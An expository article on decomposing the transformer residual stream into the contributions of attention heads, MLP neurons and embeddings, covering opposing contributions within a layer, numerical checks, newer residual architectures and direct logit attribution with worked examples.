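# Residual stream decomposition in transformers: opposing contributions within a layer and how behaviour is attributed to them

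## Background: the residual stream and two senses of opposition within a layer

Residual stream decomposition is a way of studying transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Each part of a transformer computes a vector and adds it to a running total, called the residual stream, and the model computes its output from the final total. Because the total is a sum, researchers can separate it into what each part added. Parts of the same layer can push the output in opposite directions, so their combined effect can be small even when their individual effects are large.

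### From tokens to logits

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of fixed length, which is 4096 in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Each token's vector passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), and each layer consists of an attention sublayer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) sublayer. Each sublayer computes an output from the vector and adds it back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus the output of every sublayer so far.

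The residual stream does no computation itself. Whatever a component adds stays there for all later components unless one of them cancels it. Components are usually said to "read" the stream when they multiply it by a matrix and "write" to it when they add a vector.

An attention sublayer contains many heads, each of which carries information from one position to another. For a given position, a head scores that position and each earlier one by matching a "query" vector against a "key" vector. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to mix "value" vectors from the same positions, and an output matrix converts the mixture into a vector of the stream's length. Textbooks usually describe stacking the results of all heads end to end and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent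 to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the products, which is why it is legitimate to speak of a single head's contribution.

The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to produce a longer list of numbers, the neurons (typically four for every dimension of the stream), applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the stream's dimension. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), attention mostly moves information between positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

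In GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open research models, each sublayer receives a normalised copy of the stream, and the stream itself is unchanged. Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies learned scales. The mean subtraction and learned scales can be folded into neighbouring weights, and for any one input the division multiplies the vector by a single number, so the copy can still be treated as a sum of contributions. But that number depends on the whole vector, so a component that adds a very long vector shrinks everything else in the copy that the next component receives.

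After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalised stream with a token's vector is that token's logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. Each token's vector is its output direction in the stream, and direct logit attribution scores a contribution by projecting it onto that direction.

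### Directions, and more of them than dimensions

A direction is a unit vector in the stream's space, and the dot product of the stream with it gives the amount of the stream that lies along it. Researchers work with directions because the individual coordinates have no special meaning. The stream has no privileged basis, which means that one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

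The architecture gives each token an output direction. Whether concepts also have directions is an empirical question, and the linear representation hypothesis is that they do. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) popularised a version in which each feature of the input has its own direction, and the activation is the weighted sum of the directions of the features present. The usual example comes from word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

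The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" has spread quickly. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used it in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They also complain, with some justice, that people seldom say which hypothesis they mean. The strong version is that a network represents all the features it uses linearly. The weak version is that it represents only some of them this way, which is a safer claim but also much harder to refute. Counterexamples to the strong version have accumulated. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, while accepting that directions approximate some concepts well.

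How well a linear probe detects a feature can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on a small GPT that had learned to play the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, were only 62 to 75 percent accurate at telling black discs from white. When the researchers trained the same probes to tell "my" discs from "yours", accuracy rose to 99 percent at the fourth layer. The proofs that concepts form directions apply only to the last layer, where the logits are linear in the state by construction. In the middle of a network, researchers have to test case by case whether a concept forms a direction.

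A space of 4096 dimensions has at most 4096 mutually perpendicular directions, and language models seem to need more. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) note in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that a model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others that overlap with it look slightly active too. If many unit vectors share a space of m dimensions, at least one pair must have a dot product of about 1/√m or more in size, which is 0.016 for 4096 dimensions.

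Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a set of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually active together, a network with five features and two dimensions kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, with some overlap. At first they stored them in antipodal pairs, where one feature's direction is the exact negative of another's. Two directions that point opposite ways may therefore represent unrelated concepts that merely share an axis.

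How far this applies to real models is less settled. Liu and colleagues analysed four families of open language models and found strong superposition in all of them. Barez and colleagues still class the idea as a hypothesis for large models, partly because the usual evidence, neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, can also arise without superposition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that superposition is at least mathematically possible. They prove that if at most k features are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to store m features so that a linear readout approximately recovers every one. The number of features the stream can store thus grows exponentially with its width, provided that only a few are active at once.

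### What a layer writes and what the stream holds at that depth

"Opposition within layer 20" can mean that the layer's heads and MLP write vectors that work against each other. It can also mean that the accumulated state after layer 20 contains contributions that push in two directions. Those contributions may have come from layers 3 and 11, with layer 20 adding nothing to them. Conversely, two heads in layer 20 can write large vectors that nearly cancel, leaving only a small remainder in the state.

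The stream and a sublayer's output also differ greatly in size. *Deja Vu* (2023), a paper about making inference faster, found that in OPT, an older family of open models, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after a sublayer was close to 1, while the cosine between the stream and the sublayer's output was close to 0. The stream barely changes direction because it is far longer than what any one sublayer adds, except in the first layer. For example, if the stream has length 100 and a sublayer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it, the cosine between the old and new states is 0.995. A researcher who compares only the states will conclude that the sublayer did almost nothing.

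A short vector can still have a large effect on the prediction. If the stream of length 100 has a projection of only 0.2 on some token's output direction, a sublayer that adds 3 along that direction changes the prediction more than everything before it did.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines a layer's contribution as the sum of its attention output and its MLP output, which suits the paper's purpose of comparing one layer with the next. Because the comparison uses only this sum, it can't detect any cancellation between attention and MLP inside a layer.

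### Which components can respond to which

A component that cancels another's output can be correcting it only if its input depends on that output. The heads in a layer compute in parallel from the same input state, so no head has access to another's output in that layer. If two of them write opposite vectors, neither is correcting the other, because the opposition comes from trained weights that produce opposing outputs from the same input.

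For the MLP the answer depends on the model. In the sequential design, which Barez and colleagues give as the standard one, the layer runs in two steps (normalisation left out, x for the stream):

x′ = x + Attn(x), then x_next = x′ + MLP(x′)

Here the MLP reads a state that already includes the attention output of its own layer. It can in principle detect what a head has just written and write the negative of it. The parallel design has a single step:

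x_next = x + Attn(x) + MLP(x)

When attention and the MLP run in parallel, the MLP reads the same residual stream state as the heads, so the earliest component that can respond to a head's output is in the next layer.

The motive for the parallel design was speed. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the paper on an open 20-billion-parameter model, explains that when a model is split across several processors, each addition to the stream requires a round of communication in both the forward and backward passes. Merging the two additions removes one round from each pass. In an earlier codebase, this had raised throughput by 15 percent, with comparable loss curves early in training. *Pythia* (2023) used the parallel design in all its models for the same reason.

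This difference matters because interpretability researchers use Pythia heavily. In a sequential model, an MLP that writes against its own layer's attention might be responding to the attention output. In Pythia it cannot be, however strong the opposition, so the explanation must lie in the shared input and the trained weights. Even in a sequential model, showing that the MLP responds to a head requires an experiment that changes the head's output and checks whether the MLP's output changes with it.

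### Functional and geometric opposition

Two contributions are in functional opposition when they change the same output score with opposite signs. They are in geometric opposition when their cosine similarity is negative, meaning the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Either kind of opposition can occur without the other.

In a hypothetical example, the stream has two dimensions and a token's output direction is (1, 0), so only the first coordinate affects its logit. One layer, with two heads and an MLP, writes the following.

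| Contribution | Vector | Effect on the logit | Cosine with head A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (3, 1) | +3 | 1 |
| Head B | (−2, 1) | −2 | −0.71 |
| MLP | (−0.5, 2) | −0.5 | 0.08 |
| Whole layer | (0.5, 4) | +0.5 | 0.43 |

Head A alone raises the logit by 3, but the layer as a whole raises it by only 0.5. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the layer has little influence.

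Heads A and B oppose each other in both senses. Their effects on the logit have opposite signs, and their cosine is −5 divided by √10 × √5, or −0.71. Head A and the MLP oppose each other only in their effects on the logit. Head A raises it and the MLP lowers it, but their cosine is slightly positive. The mismatch is larger if the heads are added together first. The attention sublayer then contributes (1, 2), whose cosine with the MLP is 0.76, and the two still move the logit in opposite directions. Vectors can also oppose each other geometrically but move the logit in the same direction. For example, (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a cosine of −0.6, and each raises the logit by 1.

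This happens because cosine similarity pools agreement and disagreement over every dimension, while the logit depends on only one direction, which in a real model is one among thousands.

Functional opposition is always relative to a chosen output. For a second token with output direction (0, 1), the same three contributions add +1, +1 and +2 to the logit, so none opposes another. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of prompts that forbid a model to use a certain word, reports a real case in which a late layer's MLP raises the forbidden word's logit and its attention lowers it. These opposite effects on the logit don't determine the angle between the two vectors.

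The same reasoning applies to later components, which also read from the residual stream. Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector that represents a feature in the activations from the probe vector that reads it out. In their example, the "cat" and "happy" directions are not perpendicular, but each feature can be read without interference from the other because the cat probe is perpendicular to the happy vector and the happy probe is perpendicular to the cat vector. The angle between two written vectors therefore does not determine how one contribution affects the reading of another feature. That effect depends on the contribution's dot product with the other feature's probe, and a negative product lowers the reading.

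Cosines also depend on how one measures length. Stretching the second axis of the example tenfold changes heads A and B to (3, 10) and (−2, 10). Their cosine rises from −0.71 to 0.88, while their effects on the logit remain +3 and −2. Normalisation rules out such arbitrary stretching in an actual transformer, but the analyst still chooses to use the ordinary dot product.

Geometric opposition is still informative, because a cosine that is unremarkable in two dimensions, such as −0.71, is very unlikely to arise by chance in thousands. In 4096 dimensions, two vectors drawn independently from a standard normal distribution have a cosine with mean 0 and variance 1/4096, so its typical magnitude is about 0.016. Patrawala and colleagues calculate that a cosine below −0.1 would be a six-sigma event under this baseline. The baseline overstates how unusual such a cosine is, because real layers favour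 some directions over others. When they drew vectors from each layer's actual outputs instead, a typical instance of the opposition they study was about a three-sigma event. Both baselines assume that the two outputs are independent, which is false when one component reads the other's output.

Papers also use "opposing" for quantities other than logits and angles. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) recorded the stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP, and measured its effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors spreads. At the layer the paper treats as a bottleneck, attention raised the rank by about 5 percent on average and the MLP lowered it by about 7 percent, with wide error bars. The signs were the same in all six combinations of two models and three datasets. These changes in rank don't determine the angle between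 the two contributions or their effect on any token's logit. In one of the models, Pythia-2.8B, the MLP never reads its own layer's attention output, so in that model the MLP cannot be lowering the rank in response to attention raising it.

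## Splitting a hidden state into the outputs of its components

Take one token position in a transformer. Write e for its embedding, aⱼ for the attention output of layer j at that position, and mⱼ for the MLP output of the same layer. The state after layer ℓ is

x_ℓ = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

This follows from the update rule alone, so it holds for both sequential and parallel designs, for trained and untrained weights, and for every input. GPT-2 also adds a learned position vector to the token embedding, which gives the sum one more term at the start.

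The terms have to be the vectors that the model adds to the residual stream. Most models normalise each sublayer's input and add its raw output to the stream. Gemma 2 normalises both the input and the output, and OLMo 2 normalises only the output. In both of these models, the contribution is the normalised output, so a researcher who records the output before normalisation gets terms that don't add up to the hidden state.

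### Heads, source tokens and neurons

The attention output of a layer is the sum of what its heads write, since each head has its own slice of the output matrix. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, put this into the update rule, with a_{ℓ,h} for head h of layer ℓ:

x_ℓ = x_{ℓ−1} + a_{ℓ,1} + … + a_{ℓ,H} + m_ℓ

A head's contribution splits further, by the positions it draws on. Let A_ij be the weight that the head at position i gives to position j, and z_j the vector it reads there, which in most models is the normalised state. Write W_V for the head's value matrix and W_O for its slice of the output matrix. Once the attention weights are known, the remaining steps are linear, so the head's output at position i is

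Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V z_j

Each term is an attention weight times a vector that depends only on the state at the source position. Elhage and colleagues describe the choice of which tokens to move information from as completely separable from the choice of what to move.

The attention weight alone is a poor measure of how much a source token contributes. Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their projected values have components 1, −2 and 9 along some direction. Their contributions along that direction are 0.7, −0.4 and 0.9. The token with the least attention contributes the most, and the second token's contribution opposes the other two within the same head.

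An MLP's output splits into contributions from its neurons, each of which is a fixed vector, the neuron's column of the MLP's output matrix, multiplied by the neuron's activation. *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026), a blog post, treats each head and each neuron as writing a separate additive term. In many recent models the activation is a product of two numbers. The MLP computes a "gate" vector g and a second vector u from the same input, multiplies them entry by entry, and applies an output matrix W_down. Neuron n then contributes gₙuₙ times the nth column of W_down. Because the weights fix this column, the input changes only the size and sign of the neuron's contribution.

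*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a study of how small models represent whether a statement is true, uses a shortcut for analysing a single direction v. It multiplies v by the transpose of W_down, which gives one number per neuron. Multiplying that number by gₙuₙ gives the neuron's contribution along v. These contributions sum exactly to the MLP's projection on v, apart from any bias.

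The sum must also include biases, the constant vectors that some models add after a matrix multiplication. The output biases of the attention and MLP sublayers don't belong to any head or neuron, so the analyst either gives each its own term or combines them all into one constant. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, a bias b_V on its value vectors adds the same vector W_O b_V to its output wherever it attends. Elhage and colleagues leave biases out of their equations because they can be folded into the weight matrices by adding an extra coordinate fixed at one.

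The number of terms grows quickly with each finer split. Google's open model Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with eight attention heads each. At the level of sublayers, its final state is a sum of 53 terms: the embedding, 26 attention outputs and 26 MLP outputs. Splitting attention into heads raises this to 235. At the hundredth token of a prompt, splitting the 208 heads by source position replaces them with 20,800 terms. Splitting MLP outputs into neurons produces still more terms, even in a smaller model. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (Su, 2026) uses as its test bed a 0.5-billion-parameter model with 24 layers of 2,816 neurons, which gives 67,584 neuron terms at every position.

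### Checking that the parts add up

The identity follows from the architecture, but the code that records the contributions may be wrong, so a careful study checks the recorded values against the identity. In Vicidomini's study of 14 small models from six families, the code copies a and m out of each layer as the model runs, then compares a + m with the measured change in the stream, x_ℓ − x_{ℓ−1}. If the two disagree, the analysis stops.

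The median relative error across sentences and layers was between 0.65 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.23 × 10⁻⁷. These runs used float32, a number format in which neighbouring numbers differ by at most about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ of their size, so the typical error is no larger than expected from rounding.

In lower precision, the check fails even when the code is right. A layer's change is a small difference between two large states, and subtracting them removes most of the digits the format can hold. Suppose one coordinate of the stream is 100 and a layer adds 0.2. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is commonly used to run large models, can represent 100 and 100.5 but nothing in between. The new state rounds back to 100, the subtraction gives 0, and the check reports a 100 percent error, although the recorded contribution of 0.2 is correct. In float32, the spacing near 100 is less than 0.00001. Vicidomini therefore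 used float32 for the decompositions and kept bfloat16 for runs that only extract states.

Rounding affects the model as well as the test. If a model runs in bfloat16, the coordinate in this example stays at 100, and later layers read that value. The stored state then equals the sum of the contributions plus an accumulated rounding error, which isn't part of any component's output.

Vicidomini judges the check by the median error rather than the maximum because, where a block adds almost nothing, the error calculation divides by a number close to zero and the ratio becomes very large. The paper gives this as the reason for an inflated error at block 27, which it leaves out of the interpretation. But a median can also stay low when the identity fails badly at a few layers. The error at block 27 may have another cause if that block is the last of the 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper's main model.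 Hugging Face's Transformers library returns the last state of such models after the final normalisation, where the identity doesn't apply. Reporting each layer's error alongside the length of the change would help to tell these two causes apart.

Passing the check means only that the recorded vectors add up to the right total. Code that swapped the attention and MLP labels would also pass.

### An exact sum of entangled terms

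The hidden state is exactly the sum of the embedding and the components' outputs, but each component's output depends on the state it reads. In a stream with one dimension, for example, the embedding might be 1 and attention might add 1. If an MLP with one neuron then reads the state x = 2 and writes −2 × max(0, x − 1) = −2, the final state is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

Subtracting the attention output from this total leaves −1. But removing attention and rerunning the MLP gives a final state of 1, because the MLP then reads 1 and writes nothing. So attention itself contributes +1, but it lowers the final state by 1 once the MLP's response is included.

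The MLP's −2 has no single cause either, since the embedding and the attention output together activated the neuron, and neither would have done so alone.

Researchers often call the residual stream linear, and *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an essay by John Hewitt, asks what it is linear in. Hewitt answers that a late state is linear in the outputs of the sublayers before it, each with a weight of 1 (the sum he prints leaves out the embedding). It is not linear in the previous layer's state, nor in a vector v that an experimenter adds halfway through the network. Adding v changes the input to every later sublayer, and therefore its output, so the new late state is not the old sum plus v, or plus any simple function of v. Hewitt attributes this mostly to the MLP's nonlinearity and to normalisation, and partly to attention, which also brings in information from other positions.

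He adds that the linearity people claim does not depend on residual connections. In a network without them, each state is also a linear combination of all the sublayer outputs so far, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest, so by that standard every neural network has deep linearity.

This is a good argument that the architecture does not guarantee predictable effects from adding vectors to the stream, which is how Hewitt uses it. It is a weaker argument against using the decomposition to keep track of what each component added. With weights of 1, the output of layer 3 is still a term in the final state and can be compared with the output of layer 30, whereas with weights of 0 the sum would include no earlier outputs and there would be nothing to decompose. Hewitt calls the additive updates interesting and accepts that predictions are log-linear in the last layer's state.

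It is tempting to carry the expansion further and split each MLP output into responses to the terms before it. One layer is a composition of two steps, (Id + MLP) ∘ (Id + Attn), where Id passes the state through unchanged. Multiplying this out as in school algebra gives

x + Attn(x) + MLP(x) + MLP(Attn(x))

The expansion into four terms fails because it assumes that MLP(x + Attn(x)) equals MLP(x) + MLP(Attn(x)), which is true of linear functions but not of an MLP. In the one-dimensional example, the four terms are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which sum to 2, while the true final state is 0. One can still draw the network as a set of paths from input to output, which is useful for planning experiments, but the output is not the sum of what the paths would produce separately.

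The expansion does work for attention alone if the attention weights are held at the values they took on the given input. Each head is then a linear map (again leaving normalisation aside). Elhage and colleagues use this to write a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs as a sum over paths from input token to logits. One path goes straight from the embedding to the unembedding and can only affect which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other paths goes through one head. But the attention weights are computed from the same states through a softmax, so changing an earlier term would change them too.

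The number of paths doubles with each sublayer, because a path can go through the sublayer or bypass it. Gemma-2-2B has 52 sublayers and therefore 2⁵² paths, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, which is too many to inspect. *JET Expansions of Residual Computation* generalises Taylor series to separate the paths of a residual network without extra data or training. Like any Taylor series, such an expansion has a remainder when it is cut off after finitely many terms.

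The exact split extends into the next component as far as its nonlinearity. A component first multiplies the normalised state by a matrix, so a neuron's input before the nonlinearity is a sum with one term for each earlier contribution. In the example, these terms are 1 from the embedding, 1 from attention and −1 from the bias. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output matrix of one component by the input matrix of a later one to get "virtual weights", which describe how strongly the later component reads what the earlier one wrote. The split goes no further because, as Hewitt points out, starting with a linear step does not make a function linear. It shows exactly how much each earlier component pushed the neuron towards its threshold, but how to divide the credit for the neuron's output is a matter of convention.

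### One split among infinitely many

A vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. If a layer's attention output is a and its MLP output is m, their total also equals (a + w) + (m − w) for any vector w. For any a and m, a long enough w makes these two parts point in nearly opposite directions.

The split by component is preferable because the model computes these vectors separately, and an experimenter can change one of them where it enters the stream. This rules out the arbitrary w, but the analyst still has several choices to make, and some of them affect whether a layer seems to contain opposition.

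A hidden state can be split more or less finely. Splitting by sublayer shows only the net effect of heads that oppose each other, and splitting more finely than heads can reveal further opposition, as with the three source tokens above. Splitting a head by its internal coordinates isn't meaningful, because only the product W_O W_V affects the output, and inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between W_O and W_V leaves that product unchanged. MLP neurons don't allow this change of coordinates, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

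The sign of a component's contribution can also depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose a head adds 5 to a logit on average over many texts, but 3 on the current text. Its contribution is +3 measured from zero and −2 measured from its average. In the second case, the average is included in the constant term with the biases, so both decompositions still sum exactly to the logit.

Products raise a similar problem. Vicidomini wanted to know whether the gate g or the second vector u accounts for the difference in an MLP's output between a true sentence and a false one. With subscripts t and f for the two sentences, the difference in one neuron's activation splits exactly into

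g_t u_t − g_f u_f = ū (g_t − g_f) + ḡ (u_t − u_f)

where ū and ḡ are averages over the two sentences. Here the first part belongs to the gate and the second to u. But u_f (g_t − g_f) + g_t (u_t − u_f) is just as exact and gives different shares. The symmetric version is a sensible convention, since it treats the two sentences alike, but nothing in the model singles it out.

The split can also be by input token instead of by component. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden treats each operation in the model as an input-dependent matrix multiplied by the input, and freezes those matrices at their values for one text. This gives a linear map from the text's token embeddings to the predicted output embedding, so the prediction becomes a sum with one term per input token. In double precision, the sum reproduced the output embedding with a relative error below 10⁻¹³.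 This split reconstructs the output as well as the split by component does, but it has no terms for heads or MLPs. A split into learned features has different terms again, and usually leaves some reconstruction error.

### Architectures that replace the plain sum

Some recent models no longer add every output with the same weight. In the standard design, the state tends to grow with depth, so each layer's share of it shrinks. The team behind the Kimi models calls this dilution, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

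Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several parallel ones, typically four. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, give the update in a convenient form. The model copies the embedding into every stream. Each sublayer then reads a weighted sum of the streams and computes one output v, and stream s becomes

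x⁽ˢ⁾_next = Σ_r M_sr x⁽ʳ⁾ + q_s v

The matrix M mixes the streams, and the number q_s sets how much of v goes into stream s. The model computes both from the current streams, so they vary from token to token.

Unrolling this gives a sum in which, as Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, show, every later mixing matrix multiplies each earlier output. The matrices mix streams but never the dimensions within a stream. A contribution therefore stays on the same line through the space, and only its size, and possibly its sign, can change. So each stream is still an exact sum of the embedding and the sublayer outputs,

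x⁽ˢ⁾ = c₀ₛ e + c₁ₛ v₁ + c₂ₛ v₂ + …

with a coefficient c where the plain sum has 1.

In the original hyper-connections, the entries of M can be negative, so these coefficients can be negative too. A vector that raised a logit when a layer wrote it could then be lowering that logit by the end of the network. The coefficients can also become very large. In a 27-billion-parameter model, Xie and colleagues multiplied the mixing matrices of successive layers and found that the product could amplify a signal up to about 3000 times.

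Their remedy, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adopts, is to force the entries of M to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one. Mixing then moves a contribution between streams without changing its total. Suppose a sublayer writes its output into stream 1 with weight 1 and leaves stream 2 alone, and M keeps three quarters of each stream in place and exchanges the rest. The coefficients go from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.25) to (0.625, 0.375), and always sum to 1. Mixing therefore doesn't change the average of the streams. Each sublayer adds v, multiplied by the mean of its write weights q_s, to that average, so something very close to the original identity still holds for the average. The model computes M with an iterative procedure that stops after a fixed number of rounds, so this is true only up to a small error.

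Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, point out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't carry over directly to models with several. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with four constrained streams, zeroed the streams in pairs, and then restored one stream of each pair. They froze the mixing matrices first, because the model would otherwise have recomputed them from the damaged streams and changed the coefficients of every other term. Restoring one stream undid between 58 and 84 percent of the damage on average, depending on the pair. This much overlap between streams is unsurprising if every stream is a weighted sum of the same vectors.

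Attention residuals depart further from the plain sum. Each sublayer has a learned query vector and uses it to attend over the outputs of earlier sublayers, much as a head attends over earlier tokens. *Depth Memory* (2026) writes the input to layer l as

Σ_i α_{l,i} v_i

where v₀ is the embedding, the other v_i are earlier outputs, and a softmax makes the weights α positive and lets them sum to one. The input is still an exact sum of earlier outputs, but there is no longer one state that all later components share. The same vector may have a weight of 0.3 for one reader and 0.01 for the next, so it makes little sense to ask what the stream contains after layer 20 without saying which component is reading it. For the logits, the relevant weights are those of the last read, just before the output. In one 0.5-billion-parameter model with 49 sources available at that point, *Low-Rank Attention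 Residuals* found that the weights were about as concentrated as if the model had used 19 of them equally.

With attention residuals, a later component can ignore an earlier output by giving it a weight near zero, so no other component has to write its negative. These models may therefore need less cancellation, but whether they cancel less is an open empirical question. The weights also introduce a new dependence between contributions, because they come from comparing the query with the outputs. Changing one output changes the weights of all the others in the same read, even if those outputs are unchanged.

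Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so large models use a block version. Kimi K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model in which each block spans four layers. Within a block, outputs are added with equal weight, as in an ordinary transformer, and later layers attend to the block's total. Two outputs in the same block can still cancel, which also changes the vector that determines the block's weight.

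## Scoring each contribution by its effect on the output

Splitting a hidden state produces a set of vectors, each with thousands of coordinates. To tell whether two of them help or hinder the same prediction, researchers usually use direct logit attribution, which converts each vector into a single number, the amount it adds to a token's logit.

### From vectors to logits

In Qwen3 and Llama models, the last normalisation divides the final state x by ρ, the root mean square of its coordinates, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. With the gain folded into token y's unembedding vector to give u_y, the token's logit is

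logit(y) = u_y · x / ρ

The state x is the embedding e plus every component's contribution c_k, so

logit(y) = u_y · e / ρ + Σ_k u_y · c_k / ρ

Each term on the right is the score of one contribution. All terms use the value of ρ that the model computed on this input, so the scores add up to the logit exactly. In a model with LayerNorm, ρ is the standard deviation, each contribution's mean is first subtracted from it, and the learned shift adds a constant term.

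In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) checked this sum on models that label sentences "foo" or "bar" after seeing a few examples in the prompt. They scored the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats (a margin of 2 nats makes the right label about seven times as likely). The summed scores differed from the model's actual margin by an average of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3, probably because of rounding in bfloat16. This error is small compared with the margin but not with a single head's contribution, which never exceeded 0.2 nats in Qwen3-4B.

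Papers differ in how much of the normalisation they keep. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) keeps both the gain and the scale. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) ignores normalisation, splits the logit by head and source position, and sums the scores over spans of the prompt to compare two sources of text. Leaving out the scale ρ doesn't change the signs or order of the scores at a position, because it multiplies them all by the same positive number, but leaving out the gain can change both.

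Some models also apply a nonlinear cap after the unembedding, so the scores add up to the logit before the cap. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore left two Gemma-4 models out of a comparison of linear scores.

### What the frozen scale leaves out

The scores divide up the logit that the model produced. They don't give the logit it would have produced without a component, even if every other component still wrote the same vector, because removing the component would change ρ.

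Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the model divides the final state by its length, and a token's output direction is (1, 0). If the final state is (3, 4), the logit is 3/5, or 0.6. A component that wrote (1.5, 2) gets a score of 0.3, half the logit. Without it, the state would be (1.5, 2), which has length 2.5, and the logit would still be 0.6. A component that wrote (0, 3) gets a score of zero, but without it the state would be (3, 1) and the logit would rise to 0.95.

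*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in VideoMamba, a video classifier that has a residual stream but uses recurrent layers instead of attention. Normalisation makes the logit insensitive to the stream's length, so the logit responds only to the part of the class direction at right angles to the stream. The remaining part, parallel to the stream, was 32 to 44 percent of the class direction.

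Using the logit's gradient at the final state would fix this only for very small contributions, and real ones are large. The median block moved the stream by 23.8 percent of its length, and the first block by 97 percent. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore average the gradient along the straight line from the state before a block to the state after it. A block's score then equals the change in the normalised logit from adding its output to the stream. However, the score depends on the order of the blocks, since each is measured only against what came before it.

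### One logit or a difference between two

A component that adds 5 to every logit gets a score of +5 for any token, although it doesn't change the probabilities. In GPT-2, the predicted token's logit is typically around −100, and most of that is an offset shared by the whole vocabulary.

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) test AttnLRP, a method that distributes the target logit over the input tokens. They set input embeddings to zero, once starting from the highest-scoring token and once from the lowest, and compared how fast the target's probability fell. When AttnLRP started from the raw logit, its scores summed to a negative number in 99.5 percent of examples and ranked tokens in the right direction on only 6 percent of sentences. Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary raised the share of sentences ranked in the right direction to 99 percent.

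Subtracting the average logit removes the offset shared by all tokens, but a token's centred logit can still rise while its probability falls. If a component adds 1 to the target token's logit and 5 to that of the main competing token, the average over fifty thousand tokens barely changes, so the target's score is about +1 even though the competing token gained more.

For this reason, studies with a clear pair of candidate tokens usually score the difference between their logits. As *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out, this equals the difference between their log-probabilities. It is also a projection of the stream onto the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors, and any constant added to both logits cancels.

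*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2 small. After "A report about the Impressionists", the model gives "has" a probability of 2.2 percent and "have" 0.1 percent, a logit difference of 3.1. This difference isolates the choice between singular and plural. However, a component that raises both logits by 4 scores zero, although it may be the reason the model predicts a verb at all.

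### Signed scores and the cancellation ratio

In the example layer from the background section, head A raises a token's logit by 3, head B lowers it by 2 and the MLP lowers it by 0.5. If we ignore the normalisation, their scores are 3, −2 and −0.5.

| Contribution | Score | Share of the net | Share of the absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +3 | 600% | 55% |
| Head B | −2 | −400% | 36% |
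| MLP | −0.5 | −100% | 9% |
| Whole layer | +0.5 | 100% | |

Shares of the net are hard to interpret when contributions cancel. If the MLP had written −0.9, the net would be 0.1 and head A's share would be 3000 percent. If it had written −1.1, the net would be −0.1 and head A's share would be −3000 percent, although head A's contribution would be unchanged.

Shares of the absolute total stay between 0 and 100 percent, but they lose the signs. Someone who read only the last column would think head B was responsible for a third of the prediction, when its contribution was actually negative. Summing by layer hides the opposing contributions altogether.

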